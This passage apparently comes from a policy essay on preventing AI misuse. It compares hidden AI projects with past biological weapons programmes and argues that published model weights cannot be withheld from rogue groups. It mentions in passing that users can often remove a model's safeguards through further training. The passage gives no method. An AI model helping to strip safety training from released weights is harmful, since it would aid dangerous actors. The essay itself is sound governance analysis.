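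The history of biological weapons gives Arnold's objection some weight, since Western governments were slow to understand the Soviet programme and the United States was wrong about Iraq in 2003. A secret AI project may be easier to detect than a secret biological one because it needs so much electricity and so many chips, but outsiders would still struggle to judge how close it was to success.

The plan for rogue actors has a different weakness. Nuclear material is scarce and hard to make, but anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them, and several developers already publish theirs. Once a capable model is public, nobody can withhold it from a particular group, and users can often remove its safeguards with further training. Blocking a group would then depend on restricting what it needs besides advice, such as DNA, equipment and somewhere to work.
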